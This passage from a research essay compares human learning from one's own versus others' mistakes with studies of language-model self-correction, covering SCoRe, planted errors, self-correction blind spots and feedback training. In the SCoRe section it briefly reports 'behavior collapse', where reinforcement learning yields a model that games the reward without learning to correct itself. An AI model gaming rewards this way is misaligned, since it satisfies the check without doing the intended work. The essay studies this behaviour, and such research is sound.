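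These pairs had more than off-policy data to learn from. They produced their own answers, compared them with the student's answers and the tutor's comments, and corrected each other. A partner knows less than a tutor but, unlike a film, can respond to what the other person has just said. In behavior cloning, by contrast, a program trains on a transcript without first attempting the problem or discussing it with anyone.

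The solo viewers in the 2008 experiment come closer to learning from a recording alone, though they could still try the problems and check their work against the film. They did much worse than the tutored students. This suggests that a film is a poor substitute for a tutor when the viewer has no one to talk to, but it doesn't show whether the solo viewers did worse because no one corrected their errors or just because they had less reason to think hard.

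### The same examples for two learners

In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis used yoked controls to study how people learn to sort objects into categories. Their earlier report, *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (2010), describes a version of the study with 180 students.

The objects were imaginary television antennas, which the students saw as circles of different sizes with a line across the middle at different angles. Each antenna received one of two channels, and the students had to work out which antennas received which. They learned in one of three ways:

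- Choosers adjusted an antenna's size and angle as they liked and then saw its channel.
- Yoked partners saw a chooser's antennas and their channels in the same order.
- A third group saw antennas that a computer had generated at random.

After every 16 examples, all the students classified 32 new antennas without being told which answers were right. For half of the students, the channel depended on one feature, such as whether the antenna was larger than a certain size. For the other half, it depended on size and angle together.

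In the 2010 experiment, choosers were more accurate than both other groups, whichever kind of rule they had to learn. The yoked partners did no better than the students with random examples. In the 2014 experiment, choosers and their partners also differed, but the differences depended on the kind of rule.

Two other research groups have reproduced the basic result. MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. With the one-feature rule, choosers beat people given random examples by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 2014 study. In a second test, with 196 sessions, choosers also beat yoked partners with both kinds of rule. Stanciu and Fiser (2024), in *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?*, also found that choosers did better than their yoked partners,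 in 40 pairs.

### Examples that fit the chooser's current idea

Markant and Gureckis propose that choosers do better because they pick examples to test what they currently believe. Suppose that only size matters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that antennas larger than 40 receive channel 2. A simplified version of the researchers' model gives a learner's confidence that an antenna of size x receives channel 2 as

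$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(x-b)}}$$

where b is the size at which the learner thinks the channel changes, and σ is how sharply their answers change around that point. The learner is least certain when x is close to b.

Suppose a chooser believes the channel changes at size 70, while her yoked partner believes it changes at 45. The chooser tests an antenna of size 68. If σ is 0.2, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it receives channel 2, while her partner is 99% sure that it does. When the answer turns out to be channel 2, she learns that her boundary is probably too high, but he learns almost nothing. His boundary is also slightly wrong, but no one has tested an antenna between 40 and 45, where his error would show.

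The 2010 data fit this account. Choosers who picked antennas close to the true boundary scored higher, but yoked partners who saw those same antennas did not. Partners scored higher when the antennas happened to fall close to where they seemed to place the boundary. This last result isn't conclusive, because a good chooser's antennas will also fall close to the boundary of a partner who has already worked out the right one.

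Another possibility is that choosing makes people pay more attention. In Stanciu and Fiser's experiment, choosers took 44 minutes on average and their partners took 21. In 2010, Markant and Gureckis suggested that greater engagement might lead choosers to consider more possible rules at once. In 2014, they argued against a general effect of attention. The benefit depended on the kind of rule, which supported them, since greater attention should help with any rule. The later experiments weaken this argument because choosers did better with both kinds of rule. A fairer test would give partners the same time and an equally demanding task for each antenna.

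### How choosing differs from being corrected

Learners who choose what information to get and learners who are tutored both get information that fits their current understanding. But choosers have to know where to look, while a tutor can point out a mistake the learner doesn't suspect. For example, a child who confidently puts a large level on a smaller one has no reason to ask about it.

The antenna experiments show how this can limit choosers. People tend to start by assuming that only one feature matters. In the 2010 experiment, choosers who had to learn the two-feature rule averaged only 75% correct, about what the best one-feature rule would achieve. Many were probably testing one-feature rules. A tutor watching them could have suggested that they consider both features.

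The task is also simpler than building a pyramid or writing a solution. One antenna doesn't determine the next, so a wrong answer doesn't lead the learner into unfamiliar situations. The test antennas were spread evenly over all sizes and angles, regardless of what the learner had done before. The experiments therefore don't involve the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to prevent, even though the chooser, like DAgger's learner, determines which situations get a label.

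People who choose examples for somebody else may not pick the most useful ones. Stanciu and Fiser asked participants to choose six antennas to teach an imaginary beginner. Most chose extreme cases that were easy to classify and avoided those close to the category boundary, even when they knew the boundary well. An expert's demonstrations can also leave out borderline cases.

MacDonald and Frank also tested whether people learn better when they receive random examples before choosing their own or afterwards. People had one block of each kind, in either order. Those who started with random examples were more accurate overall, chose more informative antennas, and spent less time on training. People who chose in both blocks did slightly better still, though the difference could have been chance. The researchers think the random examples gave people a first idea of the rule, which they could then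 test.

This order resembles the usual one for language models, which train first on a teacher's text and then on their own. It may not be best for every task, since MacDonald and Frank cite a word-learning experiment in which people did better if they chose first. Random examples also differ from an expert's performance, so the result is at most indirect support for starting with demonstrations.

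### What the comparisons leave out

Each of these designs changes more than whose errors the learner studies:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tutored student and pair with the film | The problems and the tutor's remarks | Whose errors the tutor addresses, and whether the learner has a tutor or a partner |
| Tutoring film and lecture, both watched in pairs | The topic, the workbook and having a partner | Whether a student appears, what the tutor explains, and how much the viewers do |
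| Chooser and yoked partner | The examples, their order and their labels | Who chooses, how well the examples fit the learner's ideas, and the time and effort involved |

None of these experiments compares students who see their own errors corrected with students who see someone else's corrected, while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by having all the students first write solutions to the same problems independently. Half would then get a tutor's written comments on their own solution. Each of the others would get one of those solutions with the same comments, but no comments on their own work. Everyone would make the same number of attempts and have the same time to study the comments and revise their work.

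Even then, the result would depend on how many different mistakes learners make. If students share a few common misconceptions, as in the physics problems that VanLehn and colleagues used, another student's corrected solution will often contain the reader's own mistake, and the two groups might learn equally well. A task in which mistakes vary more from one learner to the next would better test whether people need their own mistakes corrected.

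## Do language models trained on others' mistakes correct their own?

Researchers can control exactly which mistakes a language model is trained on, which is hardly possible with people. They can train it on corrected errors from one source, then test it on errors from another.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google models answer each question twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model had to judge for itself. Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt at mathematics problems. It corrected some wrong answers but changed more than three times as many right answers to wrong ones.

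The researchers then fine-tuned the model on stored corrections, made from attempts it had written before this training. One method, STaR, kept the cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, joined a wrong solution to a separate right solution of the same problem. In a variant of each, the researchers added pairs in which both solutions were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. They compared all this with SCoRe, their own method, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. These are percentages of all problems:

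| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right–right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Where training on stored corrections helped, the model mostly learned not to change its answers. Pair-SFT greatly reduced how often the model changed correct answers to wrong ones, but hardly increased how often it corrected wrong ones. With the extra pairs, the model stopped correcting wrong answers altogether.

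Kumar and colleagues also tracked the Pair-SFT model during training. It got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts written before training, including attempts at problems it hadn't trained on, but it got worse at correcting the first attempts it was now writing. This covariate shift appeared even though the stored errors came from an earlier version of the same model. Another learner's errors would probably be even less like the model's current ones.

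The result for programming was similar. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on HumanEval, the share of problems on which it corrected its own wrong program fell from 7.9% to 4.3%. With SCoRe, that share rose to 15.2%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall amounts to six of them. The repair test, unlike HumanEval, drew on the same collection of problems as the training, so the two tests differ in more than whose errors the model was correcting.

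### Why practice on its own attempts wasn't enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of the model's own attempts didn't teach self-correction either. Both answers improved, but the second was no better than the first, because the model learned to give its best answer straight away and keep it. Kumar and colleagues call this *behavior collapse*, and on the training problems it gets as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

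SCoRe discourages the collapse in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and the reward is unaffected if both answers are right or both are wrong.

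With the full method, the second answer beat the first by 4.4 percentage points. This gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage, to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 when STaR replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage. So using the model's own attempts accounted for only part of the gain, and the rewards mattered about as much. Even with SCoRe, most of the improvement in revising came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with just under 10% before training.

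### Planted errors that look like natural ones

Stored corrections might work better if the errors they fix closely resembled the model's own. Wu and colleagues tested this on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles that a solver can finish by always filling a cell that has only one possible number. They added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, whereas checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it.

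They trained two copies of each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. One copy was trained only on correct solutions. In the other copy's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and then the correct step.

The researchers designed the errors by studying the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions. Half of the errors they planted in addition steps were carrying errors, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. In Sudoku, half of the planted moves were invalid and half filled a cell whose number the board didn't yet determine.

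The program imitated natural errors well, at least for multiplication. For each model, the researchers took 100 solutions that contained a natural error and had the program generate 10,000 possible errors for the step where it occurred. In 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, at least one of these matched the natural error exactly.

Next, they cut solutions off just after the first error and had the copies trained on planted errors continue. Some of these solutions contained planted errors. Others contained natural errors by the twin model that had seen only correct solutions. The results included these:

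| Model and task | Natural errors the program could reproduce | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95.3% | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 99.0% | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Not measured | 94% | 8% |

Even in the mildest case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step.

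A likely reason is that planted and natural errors occur in different places. The program plants an error at a random step, which the model can usually do correctly, so the model can find the mistake by redoing the step. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating the calculation may well give the same wrong number. A natural error can therefore be much harder for the model to detect than a planted one that looks identical. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that natural errors depend on their context in a way that planted ones don't.

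The paper's title is a little too strong in saying that planted errors fail to produce self-correction. Training on them raised the share of solved Sudoku puzzles by about 10 percentage points for two of the three models. It did nothing for the third, and on multiplication the gains were below 5 points.

The largest fall in recognition, from 94% to 8%, was also on Sudoku, where nobody checked how well the planted errors matched the natural ones. The natural errors came from the twin, so the tested model might not have made the same ones itself. Wu and colleagues' results show that correcting planted errors carries over poorly to natural ones. But they didn't train any model on its own errors, so the results don't show that on-policy correction would have done better on these tasks.

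### The same mistake from another speaker

When a model leaves an error in its answer, it may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, or it may be able to tell but not correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, as if the model had written it. The easiest errors were as simple as "1 + 1 = 3".

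Tsui's measure, the *self-correction blind spot*, is

$$1-\frac{\text{share of errors put right in the model's own answer}}{\text{share of the same errors put right in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models not trained to reason at length before answering.

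Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, so the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't start. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In the usual datasets for fine-tuning chatbots, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that might begin a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

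To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples written by a reasoning model. The average blind spot on three tests fell from 90% to 22%. The model improved on mathematical tests even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so it had learned a general habit of checking. But it was still unreliable at correcting errors. On the hardest test, it reached the right answer after 23% of the errors in its own text and 30% of those in a user's message.

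The examples showed another writer correcting mistakes, so such transcripts can change how a model treats errors in its own answer. But most of Tsui's tests used errors that the tested model hadn't made. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing an error to someone else greatly helps models correct planted errors, but it exposed few of their natural ones. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

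In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the source of a claim affects whether a model corrects it. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output, or a stored memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly. The increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, with 30 problems per combination.

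The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 16.7% of false arithmetic claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning and 70% when they also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claims in its reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so the apparent source mattered more than the repetition. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help.

Final answers changed much less, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. Wu and colleagues also counted explicit corrections, a measure that can therefore underestimate how well a model recovers. The source could still affect the outcome. On problems the Qwen model could normally solve, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside.

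### Why planted errors worked in pretraining

Ye and colleagues had much more success than Wu and colleagues by including errors in a model's original training data. The point in training when the errors were introduced, the kind of error and the size of the model could each help explain the difference.

The first of these explanations has the best evidence. Ye and colleagues found that the same planted errors helped much less when they were added later through light fine-tuning, so the kind of error can't explain the difference. The timing may not be decisive either, since retraining all the weights on enough data also worked.

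Tsui's success with only 5,306 examples and similarly light fine-tuning seems to conflict with this. The results may be compatible because the models had different abilities before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B could already correct many of the errors when they came from a user, so it only had to learn to do the same in its own answers. Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction and had to learn the whole skill.

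An experiment with the same Llama model gives some support to this distinction between starting a correction and succeeding at it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on artificial examples, written by another model, that contained an off-topic opening, an admission of the mistake and a new start. They then pushed the model's internal activity towards an irrelevant subject while it was answering a question. The model tried to correct itself more often when its training contained more of these examples, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed the same.

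This was a single training recipe, and the push towards the wrong subject continued during attempted corrections. In a separate test with a larger Llama model, about 95% of corrections succeeded without the push and about half succeeded with it. The push may therefore have limited success more than the training did.

The kind of error probably matters too. When Ye and colleagues' models started on a quantity too early, they only had to choose a different one. To correct a multiplication error, a model has to redo the calculation it just got wrong. Half of the planted Sudoku errors filled a cell too early, which is closer to the errors Ye and colleagues studied, and accuracy did improve more on Sudoku than on multiplication. But Qwen2.5 recognized hardly any natural Sudoku errors. Testing this properly would require training models from the start on both kinds of error, which neither team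 did.

The studies also differed in what they measured. Ye and colleagues reported how many problems their models solved and how often the models went back, while Wu and colleagues reported the share of natural errors recognized. A model can solve more problems by making fewer mistakes, so some of the improvement Ye and colleagues found may not be self-correction.

Wu and colleagues' models were small, and larger ones might apply what they learn from planted errors more widely. Nobody in these studies tested this by training small and large models on the same planted errors. Other comparisons give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues found the same gap between stored and current errors in a commercial Gemini model, and Tsui found blind spots in models of many sizes.

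In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model avoids easy mistakes, so those it still makes are harder to correct. This agrees with the finding that natural errors are harder to correct than planted ones, but the models came from different companies and differed in much more than ability.

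### What a tutoring transcript trains a model to do

Tutoring dialogues contain many corrected errors. For example, a pupil might write that a truck exerts more force on a car than the car exerts on the truck, then revise the answer after the tutor objects. Such dialogues might help teach self-correction, but what a model learns from them depends on which turns it has to predict.

| Words the model predicts | What this trains it to do |
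| --- | --- |
| The pupil's wrong answer | Make a mistake typical of such pupils |
| The tutor's objection | Notice a mistake that another speaker has made |
| The pupil's revision | Repair a mistake after someone has pointed it out |

None of these turns requires the model to notice an unmarked mistake in its own answer. If the training skips the pupil's turns, as it might for a model meant to act as a tutor, the model practices only correcting someone else. The findings of Tsui and of Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can be good at this and still ignore the same mistake in its own answer.

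This conclusion is an inference from how next-token training works and from tests of models trained on other material. None of those tests measured how often a model trained on stored tutoring dialogues corrects its own natural errors. The dialogues might still help, because a model could learn from the tutor's turns what a mistake looks like and might use that knowledge when told to check its work.

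Rewriting the dialogue so that the same person makes, notices and repairs the mistake would bring it closer to the examples that reduced the blind spot Tsui described, but that might not be enough. Wu and colleagues' solutions already included the planted error, an admission of it and its correction, and their models still missed many natural mistakes.

### Learning to predict the tutor

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. A student model attempted a problem, and if it failed, a teacher model pointed out the mistake and the student tried again. The teacher could be the same model as the student, because its advantage came from seeing the correct solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a check found that it gave it away in only about 0.3% of cases.

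Reinforcement learning rewarded the student for reaching the right answer within a limited number of turns. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained this way on mathematics also made better use of a teacher's comments in other subjects. Its average score on three tests of puzzles, programming and language rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Reinforcement learning on single attempts at mathematics problems did not change the average.

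In another version, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments from the failed attempt alone, without seeing the correct solution. Afterwards, the model could criticize its own attempts and revise them. It improved more than models that hadn't learned to predict the comments, and even did better than a student whose teacher could read the solution.

So predicting a tutor's turns can help a model correct itself, but this experiment included two things that are missing from training on stored transcripts of other people's lessons. The teacher responded to the model's own attempts, which makes the comments on-policy correction. The model also practiced revising its answers and was rewarded when it succeeded.

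At test time, the model also took the teacher's role and criticized its attempts after finishing them. This may have let it treat its work as another speaker's, which Chen and colleagues found makes models more willing to reject a false claim. The result doesn't show that the model would stop partway through an answer to correct a mistake.

Several rounds of revision can also help for reasons unrelated to the criticism. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) points out that each new round gives a model more computation and another chance to find the answer. Giving every model the same number of rounds doesn't fully control for this. Klissarov and colleagues' examples show the original Gemini model repeating a wrong answer word for word, so a model that merely varied its answers would have been more likely to find the right one. A stricter control would let the trained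 model try again the same number of times without comments.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) provides separate evidence that the content of the comments matters. In a form of on-policy distillation, a teacher model scored a student's text. Some teachers had the correct solution, and others had a critique of the student's attempt. After an error, only teachers with a critique that explained what was wrong shifted their preferred next words towards phrases that begin a correction. Quoting the faulty passage helped locate the error but did not produce this shift without an explanation. A tutoring transcript in which the tutor just supplies the next step may therefore be poorer training material than one in which the tutor explains the mistake.
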